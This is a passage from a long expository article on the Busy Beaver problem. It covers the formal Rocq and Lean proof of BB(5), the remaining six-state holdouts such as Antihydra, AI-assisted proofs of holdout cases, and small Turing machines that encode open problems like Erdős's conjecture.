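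Finding such an automaton can take weeks of computing, but checking it is easy. The proof therefore includes precomputed automata for 23 machines and only checks them.

Finite automata cannot recognize some sets of strings, such as the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, because an automaton with a fixed memory cannot count arbitrarily many 0s. A weighted automaton also keeps a running total, so it can add 1 for each 0, subtract 1 for each 1, and check that the result is 0. Weighted automata settle 17 machines. Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that ordinary automata cannot settle them, because an intensive search found none that do.

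### The thirteen individual proofs

No decider in the proof settled the last 13 machines. Georgiev had picked out all of them in 2003, either as holdouts or as machines that he thought he could settle by hand. They include:

- Five "finned" machines, which store three numbers on the tape and keep a fixed linear relation between them. They would halt if the relation ever failed.
- Five "shift overflow counters", which run two binary counters at opposite ends of the tape. When one counter overflows, the machine begins a complicated reset, and it would halt if a counter overflowed again before the reset ended.
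- Skelet #10, which runs two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers. For example, it can represent 17 as 13 + 3 + 1. It would halt if the counters got out of step.

The remaining two machines are Skelet #1 and Skelet #17.

#### Skelet #1

Skelet #1 turned out to loop while drifting along the tape, like the machine worked through above. But it starts repeating only after about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes 8,468,569,863 steps. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the first repetition.

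Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with an accelerated simulator, which can skip over huge numbers of steps. Ligocki then analysed the machine, but titled one blog post about it "Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think". Maja Kądziołka proved the result in Rocq, the proof assistant then called Coq, and reported the proof in *Skelet #1 is a translated cycler*, written under the name mei (2023), in August 2023.

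#### Skelet #17

Skelet #17 was the last five-state machine to be settled. It stores a list of whole numbers on its tape, writing each number n as n copies of 10 and putting an extra 1 between numbers, so 2, 1, 3 becomes 1010 1 10 1 101010. The machine changes the list by complicated rules related to Gray code, a way of counting in binary that changes only one digit at a time. It would halt if the first two numbers were 0 and all the others were even.

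A contributor, savask, worked out this description. Xu (2024) then proved that the machine passes through an endless series of lists of the form (0, 2, 4, …, 2²ᵏ, 0), so it never halts. Each list leads to one whose largest number is 2²ᵏ⁺² instead of 2²ᵏ.

Xu had sketched the argument in 2023. A contributor known as mxdys produced the formal proof, which is almost 7,000 lines long and was the last step in determining BB(5). *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024) dates the formal proof to May 2024. Xu describes it as an adaptation of the sketch, while Blanchard and colleagues say it uses a different proof.

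### Verification in Rocq and Lean

The bbchallenge project did not initially plan a formal proof. In the talk slides *Coq proof of the 5th Busy Beaver value*, Stérin recalls having "only dreamnt" of some formal proofs and expecting them to take five years. In 2022, Nathan Fenner began verifying deciders in another system, Dafny. Kądziołka started working in Rocq in 2023 and, with Jason Yuen, proved 12 of the 13 individual cases. In 2024, mxdys combined this work with new deciders and a verified enumeration.

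bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024) announced the result on July 2. Most participants had thought it impractical to run the whole enumeration inside a proof assistant. The Rocq proof, Coq-BB5, first establishes that the enumeration and deciders are correct and then runs them on all 181,385,789 machines. It has 37,827 lines, including Kądziołka's proofs. Checking it originally took about 13 hours on a laptop, and later improvements reduced this to 45 minutes.

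A reader who trusts Rocq has to check only a 121-line file, which defines Turing machines and states the theorem. Two Rocq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, confirmed that the theorem means BB(5) = 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues also asked experts to check that the proof does not exploit a bug in Rocq.

The paper by Blanchard and colleagues, which explains the proof for human readers, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the computer science conference STOC in 2026. A second proof assistant, Lean, has confirmed the result. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet had used Anthropic's Claude to translate the proof into Lean by July 14, 2026, except for the arguments about Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The Lean proof for Skelet #17 followed on July 16 and the one for Skelet #1 on July 25.

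### Which axioms the proof needs

BusyBeaverWiki bases the lower bound of 6 for N_ZF on the Rocq proof. Rocq and Lean are both stronger than ZF, so neither formal proof shows by itself that ZF can prove the result.

Coq-BB5 adds only one axiom to Rocq's logic, functional extensionality, under which two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. This holds in ZF because a function there is a set of pairs of inputs and outputs, so two functions that always give the same result are the same set.

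The methods used to classify these machines don't use Rocq's extra strength. If a machine halts, a proof in ZF can list the steps of its run. If it has a closed set of configurations, a finite check shows that no step leaves the set, and induction on the number of steps then shows that the machine never halts. The proofs for individual machines use similar reasoning about whole numbers and finite lists. All of this can be done in ZF, so ZF proves that BB(5) = 47,176,870. N_ZF is therefore at least 6, and the machine described in the previous section shows that it is at most 215 if ZF is sound.

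PA is probably enough as well, since it can encode tapes and automata as numbers and has induction, although Blanchard and colleagues don't discuss this. The four-state proof uses only loops, n-gram sets and two repeated-word lists, so the same reasoning shows that PA proves BB(4) = 107 and that N_PA is at least 5.

For five states, the only doubt is whether PA can carry out the individual proofs. PA can prove that Skelet #1 never halts by tracing its run until the loop begins and then using induction, though that proof would be far too long to write down. The finned machines have certificates much like weighted automata, and PA can verify these certificates. Seven machines remain: the five shift overflow counters, Skelet #10 and Skelet #17. Their proofs also appear to need only induction on numbers and finite lists. Confirming that N_PA is at least 6 would require checking that PA can express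 every step of those seven proofs.

### From five states to six

The five-state proof works through a list and settles each machine on it, but gives no general reason why small machines must be easy to settle. A longer list may include machines that cannot be settled this way. Five states also required more powerful methods than four. Ordinary finite automata can describe all the closed sets in the four-state proof, but the five-state proof also uses weighted automata and 13 individual proofs.

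The classification also depended partly on luck. Aaronson compares the five-state champion's rule to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. The champion reached a halting value after 14 rounds, so nobody had to prove anything about its long-term behaviour. Some six-state machines follow similar rules and have shown no sign of halting. Blanchard and colleagues call it "surprising (and lucky!)" that no five-state machine poses such a problem.

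However, a question about a machine's halting can stay open for a long time and still have a provable answer. Skelet #17 remained open for more than 20 years after Georgiev listed it, and the eventual proof needed no new axioms. Forecasts have also been poor. Radó thought the four-state case hopeless, and Brady thought nobody would ever settle the five-state case. Continuing what they call "a long standing tradition of hope", Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

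## The undecided six-state machines

There are 25¹², or about 60 quadrillion, six-state machines. By 30 October 2026, researchers had settled all but 608 of them, counting equivalent machines once. If ZF can settle these as well, N_ZF is at least 7. If one of them runs forever and ZF cannot prove that it does, N_ZF is 6.

### How the list of holdouts shrank

mxdys, who completed the formal proof for five states, also keeps the list of six-state holdouts, along with a partial proof in Rocq. Two holdouts are equivalent if settling one also settles the other. For example, three holdouts run the same program but start it in different states. Without this grouping, the October list has 1,303 machines.

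| Date | Holdouts |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,094 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

The big drop in holdouts in May 2024 came from running the deciders from the five-state proof on six-state machines. According to BusyBeaverWiki, this left 35,788 of the 181,851 holdouts on an earlier list, settling about four-fifths of them.

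The count also falls when someone shows that two holdouts are equivalent. Such equivalences account for most of the drop from 1,161 to 1,104 in April 2026. Much of the later progress came from new proofs. The list shrank by 262 entries in the first seven months of 2026 and by another 456 in the next three months.

Every remaining holdout has run for at least ten trillion steps, but some may still halt. In August 2026 a contributor called prurq used accelerated simulators to run four holdouts until they halted, and others reported proofs that four more halt. None of these machines ran longer than the record holder from June 2025.

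### AI solvers

BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of the progress in September to AI solvers. A month earlier, mxdys had used a language model to write proofs for 20 holdouts. The model also produced 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find settings that let existing deciders settle ten more machines. When BusyBeaverWiki reported this, mxdys had confirmed only two of the 20 proofs. By 4 September, mxdys had settled 16 of the other 18 machines.

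Many of the machines removed from the list in September resemble the five-state machines that needed individual proofs. The 24 September update removed 31 shift overflow counters that behave alike and two machines that, like Skelet #1, turned out to have very long loops.

AI systems have had similar success with machines that have two states and five tape symbols. In September, prurq used GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, to settle 21 of the 60 holdouts there. By early October there were 22 such proofs, all in Lean, and one more machine had turned out to halt. By 3 November, mxdys had confirmed the 22 proofs in Rocq, which left 37 holdouts.

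### Antihydra

The best-known six-state holdout is Antihydra. mxdys noticed its irregular behaviour in June 2024, and a contributor called Racheline soon worked out the arithmetic behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives its program:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
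| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, stay in E |
| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

After 11 steps, the tape holds four 1s, and the machine is in state E on the blank square to their right. From then on, the tape keeps returning to a block of *a* 1s, a single 0, and a block of *b* 1s, with the head in state E on the next blank square. We call this tape (*a*, *b*), so the machine reaches (0, 4) after 11 steps.

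The machine then makes the right-hand block about half as long again. It repeatedly removes two 1s from the end of the block and adds three 1s to a new block further right. Here is how it gets from (2, 8) to (4, 14), with bold type marking the square under the head:

| Steps since (2, 8) | Tape |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 0 11111111 **0** |
| 12 | 11 0 111111 **0** 111 |
| 30 | 11 0 1111 **0** 111111 |
| 54 | 11 0 11 **0** 111111111 |
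| 111 | 1111 0 11111111111111 **0** |

In the last 57 steps, the machine uses up the remaining pair and adds two 1s to the left-hand block. If b is odd, three 1s remain at this stage instead of two, and the machine removes a 1 from the left-hand block. If that block is already empty, the machine reads a 0 in state F and halts.

This gives three rules:

- If b is even, the next tape is (a + 2, 3b/2 + 2).
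- If b is odd and a is not 0, the next tape is (a − 1, (3b + 3)/2).
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The rules become simpler if we replace b with x = b + 4. Then x starts at 8, and each new value is the old one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. The number a is a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even value of x, and goes down by 1 for each odd value. The first dozen values are:

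| x | Even or odd | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |
| 135 | odd | 10 |
| 202 | even | 12 |
| 303 | odd | 11 |
| 454 | even | 13 |
| 681 | odd | 12 |

Antihydra halts if the counter would ever fall below 0, which happens exactly when more than twice as many odd values as even ones have appeared.

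#### The odds of halting

Even and odd values seem to occur about equally often and in no particular order. Suppose we treat the parity of each value as a coin flip, so that the counter goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let r be the probability that the counter ever reaches 1 below its current value.

Half the time, it does so on the next flip. Otherwise it goes up by 2 and then has to come down by 1 three separate times, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³. The solution that applies here is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. (The equation also holds for r = 1, but the counter tends to rise, so it isn't certain to come back down.)

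A counter at c has to come down by 1 a total of c + 1 times to fall below 0, so the probability of ever halting is r^(c + 1). This is 62% at the start and about 1 in 521 after the dozen values above, when the counter is at 12.

Researchers have computed 2³⁸ values, or about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 137 billion. The estimated probability of halting is below 1 in 10^28,723,042,564. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, the journalist Brubaker describes such cases with John Conway's word "probviously", which means that a probability argument makes the answer seem obvious, although nobody can prove it.

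#### Why the estimate is not a proof

Each of Antihydra's values is determined by the one before, so the values are not random. The estimated probability also doesn't depend on x, so it would be the same if we left the counter at 137 billion but set x to 1. But 1 multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down is 1 again, so every later value would be odd and the counter would certainly fall below 0.

A proof therefore has to use some fact about the sequence of values that starts at 8. It would be enough to show that even values always make up at least a third of the total, without showing that even and odd values are equally common, but nobody has proved either.

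The sequence begins with three even values because 8 can be halved three times. Similarly, 681 begins a run of three odd values (681, 1021 and 1531) because 681 − 1 = 680 can be halved three times. Antihydra would halt if it reached a run of odd values longer than its counter. That would now require a value of x for which x − 1 can be halved more than 137 billion times, which nothing known about the sequence rules out.

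BusyBeaverWiki relates the problem to older questions about powers of 3/2. Counting from n = 0, the nth value of x is ⌊K × (3/2)ⁿ⌋ + 1, where K is a constant of about 7.86. K is itself defined from the sequence, so the formula is not a shortcut to later values. In a similar problem that also remains open, Kurt Mahler asked whether there is a positive number ξ for which the fractional part of ξ × (3/2)ⁿ is always less than ½.

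Antihydra's rule looks like the one in the Collatz conjecture, but Brubaker explains that the two problems have no known exact link, so solving one would not automatically solve the other. People still sometimes claim that the machine encodes the conjecture. The Collatz conjecture is about every starting number, and if a particular number reaches 1, a calculation can show it. Antihydra has only one starting number, but the task is to prove that its sequence never reaches a halting value.

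A closer comparison is the Collatz rule with 5x + 1 in place of 3x + 1. The sequence starting at 7 appears to grow forever under this rule, but nobody has proved that it does.

### Cryptids that should halt and Cryptids that should not

Busy Beaver researchers call machines like Antihydra Cryptids, after legendary animals such as Bigfoot. BusyBeaverWiki has 20 entries for six-state Cryptids, one of which covers 16 related machines. It sorts them by what probability arguments predict:

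| Prediction | Entries |
|---|---|
| runs forever | 9 |
| halts | 10 |
| could do either | 1 |

A small change to Antihydra's counter reverses the coin-flip argument's prediction. If the counter went up by 1 for even values and down by 2 for odd ones, it would tend to fall, and the argument would predict that the machine halts. This modified machine does halt, because its counter is at 0 after the value 681, and the next value, 1021, is odd and takes it below 0.

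Ten of the Cryptids, including Lucy's Moonlight, should halt according to the probability argument, but none has done so in any run that researchers can follow. PA and ZF can prove that any halting machine halts, so one of these ten can be independent of them only if it runs forever, contrary to that argument. They are therefore poor candidates for machines that ZF cannot settle.

The better candidates are the nine that should run forever: Antihydra and four machines like it, and Space Needle and three machines like it. For Space Needle, researchers look for a power of 2 in a sequence of growing numbers. In September 2026 a contributor called Seiji extended the sequence to 100 million terms without finding one. The last term has about 94 million binary digits, so to be a power of 2 it would have to be divisible by 2 about 94 million times. No term so far is divisible by 2 more than 25 times.

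The machine that could plausibly either halt or run forever has an estimated two-in-five chance of halting. If it doesn't halt, it should eventually repeat a cycle while drifting along the tape. If it does either, following the run far enough would in principle settle the question in PA, as with Skelet #1.

### An AI search for new Cryptids

*At the Limits of Computability* describes a system from Google DeepMind that looks for the arithmetic behind a machine's behaviour. The researchers applied it to the 1,094 six-state holdouts on the June 2026 list and to 69 holdouts with more tape symbols. It works in four stages:

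1. A simulator runs the machine for five million steps. A program then rewrites the tapes as blocks of repeated symbols and picks out the 100 most common patterns.
2. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a short program that predicts how the block lengths change. It can test its rules by starting the machine on any tape it chooses.
3. If the program predicts every recorded change correctly, Gemini writes a proof of each rule in ordinary mathematical language, then checks and revises it.
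4. A group of Gemini agents turns the proofs into Lean, correcting the rules where necessary. They have up to 72 hours.

Being able to choose the tape matters because some rules never apply in the real run. For Antihydra, the recorded run shows the rules for even and odd blocks but never the halting rule. A program based only on that run would wrongly predict a left-hand block of −1 ones when the machine should halt. Starting the machine with an empty left-hand block and nine 1s on the right makes it halt, which reveals the missing rule.

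The system found promising rules for 52 machines, 50 of them with six states. It eventually proved exact rules for 26 machines. Contributors to the Busy Beaver search had already analysed 15 of these. The other 11 all have six states, and nobody had published an analysis of them. Seven of the 11 came from a second stage, in which a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could choose which machines to work on.

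One of the new machines repeatedly turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into another pair. Starting from (0, 9), it produces (4, 6), (7, 12), (7, 30), (1, 75), (36, 12), (36, 30) and (27, 84). The rule depends on whether b is odd or even and how large it is compared with a. For example, if b = 2k + 1 and k is greater than a, the next pair is (k − a, 6a + 6). For (1, 75), k is 37, so the next pair is (36, 12).

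If b is odd, the machine halts when b is 2a − 1 or 2a + 1. If b is even and a is not 0, it halts when b is 2a + 12 or 2a + 14. The machine came close to halting at the fourth pair, (7, 30), where it would have halted if b had been 26 or 28.

For the 11 new machines, the Lean proofs reduce the halting question to a question about numbers but don't answer it, so the machines remain holdouts. The DeepMind researchers provisionally call them Cryptids, using the word for any holdout with an exact and compact mathematical description. The Busy Beaver community calls a machine a Cryptid only if its problem also looks hard. The 11 problems are new, so some may turn out to be easy.

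The search looks for Collatz-like rules, so its results are weak evidence about how many of the remaining holdouts have such rules.

### Conway's theorem

Conway proved in 1972 that no program can solve every problem of the Collatz type. People often mention this theorem when they discuss Cryptids, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is impossible to settle.

A generalised Collatz rule divides the current value by a fixed number and uses the remainder to choose a formula for the next value. In the original rule the fixed number is 2, so one formula applies to even numbers and another to odd numbers. Conway proved that no program can correctly determine, for every such rule and starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1.

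The proof uses a single number as a computer's memory. For example, 72 = 2³ × 3² can store the numbers 3 and 2 as the exponents of its prime factors. Each step of the rule "if x is divisible by 3, multiply it by 2/3" removes one factor of 3 and adds one factor of 2, so the sequence is 72, 48, 32. Since 32 = 2⁵, the rule has added 2 to 3 and stored the sum as the exponent of 2.

More primes can store more numbers, and others can keep track of the current instruction. This is enough to imitate a register machine like the one in O'Rear's program, which adds 1, subtracts 1 and tests for 0. Register machines can imitate any Turing machine, so every Turing machine M has a generalised Collatz rule and a starting number whose sequence reaches 1 if and only if M halts. A program that could decide, for every such rule and starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1 would solve the halting problem.

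The theorem is about a program that has to handle every rule. For one rule and one starting number, a correct program always exists, because it only has to print "yes" or "no", though we may not know which. Some problems in the class are easy. If the rule is to double x, a sequence that starts at 2 never reaches 1.

Conway later turned his method into a programming language called FRACTRAN, in which a program is a list of fractions. Busy Beaver researchers have classified small FRACTRAN programs in the same way as Turing machines. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved that the last 140 holdouts of size 21 run forever. By April, only three holdouts of size 22 remained. No method can settle every FRACTRAN program, but every program up to size 21 has been settled.

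Conway's theorem implies that some Collatz-like problems are independent of ZF, assuming ZF is sound. Translating the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory gives one such problem. But the translated rule would have a huge number of cases, whereas Antihydra's multiplication rule has two. Conway's proof gives no reason to think that a rule as simple as Antihydra's could simulate a search through proofs. *At the Limits of Computability* calls it "speculative" that six-state Cryptids come close to the limits of what ZFC can prove.

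### Unsolved, hard and independent

All 608 entries on the October list are unsolved, meaning only that nobody had published an accepted proof for them by then. For example, mxdys added a holdout called BMO9 to a collection of puzzles about these machines on 1 August 2026, and it was solved by 24 September.

Calling a machine hard is a judgement about current methods, usually based on the machine's resemblance to a well-known problem that has resisted many attempts. In August 2026, researchers debated which machines should count as hard. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Shawn Ligocki observed that all the widely accepted Cryptids rely on Collatz-like randomness. Ligocki suggested treating difficulty as a matter of degree. On that view, a machine that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would have been a fairly easy Cryptid, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

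Judgements of difficulty can also change quickly. The first formal argument that one six-state machine never halts assumed the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result that limits how close to zero certain nonzero combinations of logarithms can be. In September 2026 contributors completed a formal proof that didn't need the theorem.

Independence from a particular theory needs its own proof, and nobody has proved that whether any six-state machine halts is independent of PA or ZF. The smallest machines with such a proof have 192 states for PA and 215 for ZF, and their builders designed them to search for contradictions. Antihydra's arithmetic has no known connection to the consistency of any theory.

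The best-known method for proving independence in set theory doesn't help show that ZFC cannot settle whether a six-state machine halts. Gödel and Paul Cohen described models of set theory in which the continuum hypothesis is true and others in which it is false, which showed that ZFC cannot settle it. Their constructions don't change the natural numbers, so they don't change whether a machine halts.

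A proof that whether Antihydra halts is independent of ZF would also show that it never halts. Independence is therefore a stronger claim than the claim that it never halts, and nobody has proved either.

Independence also depends on the theory. If someone proved in ZF that Antihydra is independent of PA, the same argument would give a ZF proof that Antihydra never halts. N_PA would then be at most 6, but Antihydra would not be independent of ZF.

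## Indirect evidence about where unprovability begins

If ZF is sound, the proofs so far place N_ZF between 6 and 215. Guesses about where it lies in that range depend on indirect evidence, such as how long small machines can run and which open problems they can encode.

### Aaronson's conjectures

In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). If he is right, N_ZF is at most 20 and N_PA is at most 10.

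For ZF, Aaronson relied partly on the speed of progress. People began shrinking machines whose halting ZF cannot settle only in 2015, and by 2020 two or three people, working now and then, had cut the number of states from more than a million to fewer than a thousand. Aaronson saw no reason to think they were near the true threshold. In a comment on Aaronson's 2025 post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Nick Drozd predicted that machines far smaller than the 643-state record of the time could search for a contradiction in ZF. Sixteen months later, the record was 215 states.

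A machine that searches for contradictions in ZF probably can't be shrunk to 20 states. There are 81⁴⁰ tables with 20 states, and if we ignore the names of the states, picking one out takes about 200 bits, as much information as 25 characters of plain text. A 215-state table holds about 2,800 bits. Nobody has shown that 200 bits are too few for the axioms of set theory, the rules of logic and a search, but if ZF can't settle whether some 20-state machine halts, that machine more likely does something other than search for contradictions. The shrinking records are good evidence for a threshold below 215 states and much weaker evidence for one below 20.

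Aaronson's other reason was that some machines with five and six states already follow rules like the one in the Collatz conjecture. He asked how many more states independence could require.

He put the threshold for PA lower because mathematicians know fairly simple theorems that PA cannot prove. One is Goodstein's theorem. Another, by Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, concerns a hydra that grows new heads whenever someone cuts one off, yet always loses in the end. Shawn Ligocki pointed out in 2025 that either theorem is hard to turn into a small machine because no finite calculation could refute it. A machine would have to test a consequence of the theorem that has finite counterexamples, such as Con(PA), which again requires a search through proofs.

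Finding one 20-state machine whose halting ZF cannot settle would confirm the conjecture about ZF. To refute it, someone would have to show that ZF settles whether each 20-state machine halts, which Aaronson considers "astronomically harder" than resolving whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

A new record for the running time of a six-state machine led Aaronson to suggest in 2025 that his estimate should be lower. He wrote that ZFC might already fail to settle whether some machine with 7, 8 or 9 states halts.

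### How long six-state machines can run

The record is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Each double arrow stands for a tower of 10s, and we work out a chain of them from the right:

1. 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s. Call this number A.
2. 10↑↑A is a tower of A tens. Call this number B.
3. The machine runs for more than 10↑↑B steps, a tower of B tens.

The lower bound on BB(6) rose in a few large jumps:

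| Year | BB(6) is greater than | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10^36,534 | Pavel Kropitz |
| 2022 | 10↑↑15 | Pavel Kropitz |
| 2025 | 10↑↑10,000,000 | mxdys |
| 2025 | 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 | mxdys |

Only about a week separated the two records of 2025. Aaronson reported the second as 2↑↑2↑↑2↑↑9, which is a weaker bound.

The champions of 2022 and 2025 work in the same way as the five-state champion, according to Ligocki's explanation in the comments on Aaronson's post. Each machine applies a function to a number, divides the result by a fixed number, and halts if it gets a particular remainder. Otherwise it applies the function again. The five-state champion's function roughly multiplies by 5/3. The 2022 machine uses an exponential function, and the 2025 machine, which is the current champion, uses one that produces towers of exponents.

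A Turing machine builds such functions by putting loops inside loops. Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives powers, and repeated powers give towers. The 2025 machines need fewer states because they use shift overflow counters, the same device that made five of the five-state machines hard to settle. A binary counter with k digits takes about 2ᵏ increments to overflow, so running it until it overflows is roughly like applying an exponential function, and one more loop around the counter gives a tower.

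Nobody can simulate these runs step by step, but knowing the remainders is enough to prove that the machine halts. Suppose a machine halts if 2^(2^100), a number with more than 10²⁹ digits, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. When divided by 7, the powers 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on leave remainders that repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 1, so we need only the exponent's position in this cycle. The exponent 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which puts it in the first position, so the remainder is 2 and the machine halts.

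This shortcut doesn't always exist. Lucy's Moonlight, one of the six-state Cryptids that should halt, also applies an exponential function and then checks a remainder after division by 3. Its exponential function contains a Collatz-like process of its own, and Ligocki knows of no way to find the remainder without running that process.

### From long runs to unprovability

When a reader named Matus asked why a huge running time should make independence more likely, Aaronson replied, "Truthfully I have no idea." He added only that he should lower his earlier estimate of where independence begins, whatever it had been.

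The record itself cannot be an example of independence, because PA can prove that any halting machine halts.

Zelinsky's reason for the inference was that very fast growth is one way a statement can become independent of a theory. Goodstein's theorem is unprovable in PA for this reason. The number of steps in Goodstein's process grows so quickly with the starting number that it eventually overtakes every function that PA can prove is defined for all numbers. But PA still proves every individual case, even the one that starts from 4, where the number of steps has about 121 million digits. A machine that starts on a blank tape has only one run, so it has no growth rate to compare with those functions.

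Zelinsky also argued, more convincingly, that the record shows how complicated six-state machines can be, which makes it more plausible that ZFC cannot settle whether some of them halt. Six states are enough for several nested loops and a test for when to stop, and hardly anyone could have been sure of that when the best bound was 10^36,534.

Even so, fast growth is only loosely related to how hard a machine is to analyze. mxdys understood the champion well enough to verify its running time in a proof assistant. Antihydra multiplies a number by only about 3/2 in each round, but nobody has been able to prove that it runs forever.

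In May 2025 Kropitz found a seven-state machine whose running time takes eleven arrows in a row to write, where each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it. Ligocki then bet John Tromp $1,000 that within ten years someone would prove that BB(7) exceeds Graham's number, which is too large to write conveniently even with arrows. Such a proof would show that seven states can express a great deal, but it would rely on a machine that people can prove halts.

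### A machine for Erdős's conjecture

Small machines can also test well-known open problems. In 1979 Paul Erdős conjectured that 1, 4 and 256 are the only powers of 2 that are sums of distinct powers of 3. For example, 256 = 3⁵ + 3² + 3 + 1. Such a sum has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, where 256 is 100111, so the conjecture is that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 in base 3.

Stérin and Woods (2021), in *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)*, describe a 15-state machine that halts exactly if this is false. They first built a version with five states and four tape symbols (0, 1, 2 and blank), which is easier to follow. Here is its program, with the states renamed:

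| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | move right | write 2, move right | write 1, move right, go to Carry | move left, go to Search |
| Carry (start) | write 1, move right, go to Double | write 0, move right | move right | write 1, move right, go to Double |
| Search | move left | move left | move left, go to Rewind | move left, go to Count |
| Rewind | move left | move left | move left | move right, go to Double |
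| Count | write 1, move right, go to Rewind | write 2, move right, go to Rewind | halt | write 0, move right, go to Rewind |

The tape holds the current power of 2 in base 3 with its digits reversed, so the machine can double it from left to right, starting with the ones digit. For 64, which is 2101 in base 3, the tape reads 1 0 1 2. The machine doubles the first three digits to 2, 0 and 2. Twice the last digit is 4, or 11 in base 3, so the machine writes 1 and enters the Carry state. It then reaches a blank square and writes the carried 1. The tape now reads 2 0 2 1 1, which is 128 in base 3 with its digits reversed.

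The head then moves left in the Search state, looking for a 2. If it finds one, as it does here, the machine rewinds and doubles again. If no digit is a 2, the head reaches a separate square that counts these exceptions. That square changes from blank to 0 for the number 1, to 1 for 4, and to 2 for 256. The next exception would make the machine halt.

To use only two symbols, Stérin and Woods replaced each square with a pair: 00 for a blank, 01 for 0, 10 for 1 and 11 for 2. The new machine usually needs three states for each old one, one to read the first half of a pair and two to remember it. Count needs only two states and Carry needs four, so the total is 15. The machine reaches 2²⁰ after 741 steps, compared with 333 for the four-symbol version.

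Knowing BB(15) would reduce Erdős's conjecture to a finite calculation, just as knowing BB(25) would for Goldbach's conjecture. If ZF cannot settle Erdős's conjecture, N_ZF is at most 15.

The conjecture is almost certainly true. The number 2ⁿ has about 0.63n digits in base 3, and if the digits were random, each would be 0 or 1 with probability 2/3. Saye, in *On Two Conjectures Concerning the Ternary Digits of Powers of Two*, checked every n up to about 5.9 × 10²¹ and found no new exception. The chance of an exception at any larger n is less than 1 in 10 to the power 6 × 10²⁰, assuming random digits.

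The proven bounds are much weaker than this estimate. Władysław Narkiewicz showed that the number of exceptions with n up to N grows no faster than about N^0.63. For N equal to a million, N^0.63 is about 6,000, but only three exceptions are known. Yu (2026) lowered the exponent slightly in November, in *Ternary expansions of 2ⁿ*. No one has yet proved even that there are finitely many exceptions (*Repunit Coordinates for the Erdős Ternary-Digit Problem*, 2026).

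Erdős posed the problem without Turing machines in mind, and mathematicians had already found it difficult. The 15-state machine shows that determining BB(15) is at least as hard as solving that problem. It gives no evidence that the problem is independent of ZF, because nobody knows of any link between the base-3 digits of powers of 2 and the consistency of a theory.

### Machines for Goldbach, Collatz and Riemann

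The same approach works for any conjecture that a finite calculation could refute:

| Problem | States | Is there a proof that the machine is correct? | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's conjecture | 15 | yes, by hand | open in November 2026 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 25 | yes, in Lean | open in September 2026 |
| Weak Collatz conjecture | 124 | none by 2021 | open |
| Riemann hypothesis | 744 | none published by 2021 | proved in November 2026 |

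The original Collatz conjecture is missing because a counterexample's sequence might grow forever, and Stérin and Woods know of no way for a machine to detect that. A machine could detect the other kind of counterexample, whose sequence returns to its starting number without reaching 1. The weak conjecture is only about sequences that return to their starting number.

Careful programming has made the Goldbach machines much smaller. Yedidia and Aaronson's 2016 version had 4,888 states. A programmer using the name Code Golf Addict reduced this to 27, and a later machine has 25. The size of a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to how many states a problem needs, which supports Aaronson's argument from the speed of progress.

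The status of such problems can also change quickly. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors (one), so Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 8 + 2, where 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this weaker statement for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and Lean confirmed the proof, as 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported. A machine that searched for a counterexample to the weaker statement would have been a holdout in summer 2026 and known to run forever by autumn.

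### What the Riemann proof suggests

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis by supposing that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n stays within the range of error that such random choices would produce. A machine can search for a violation by checking an explicit version of this limit for one n at a time.

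The November proof shows that the 744-state machine, which Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson built, runs forever, provided that it does what its builders intended.

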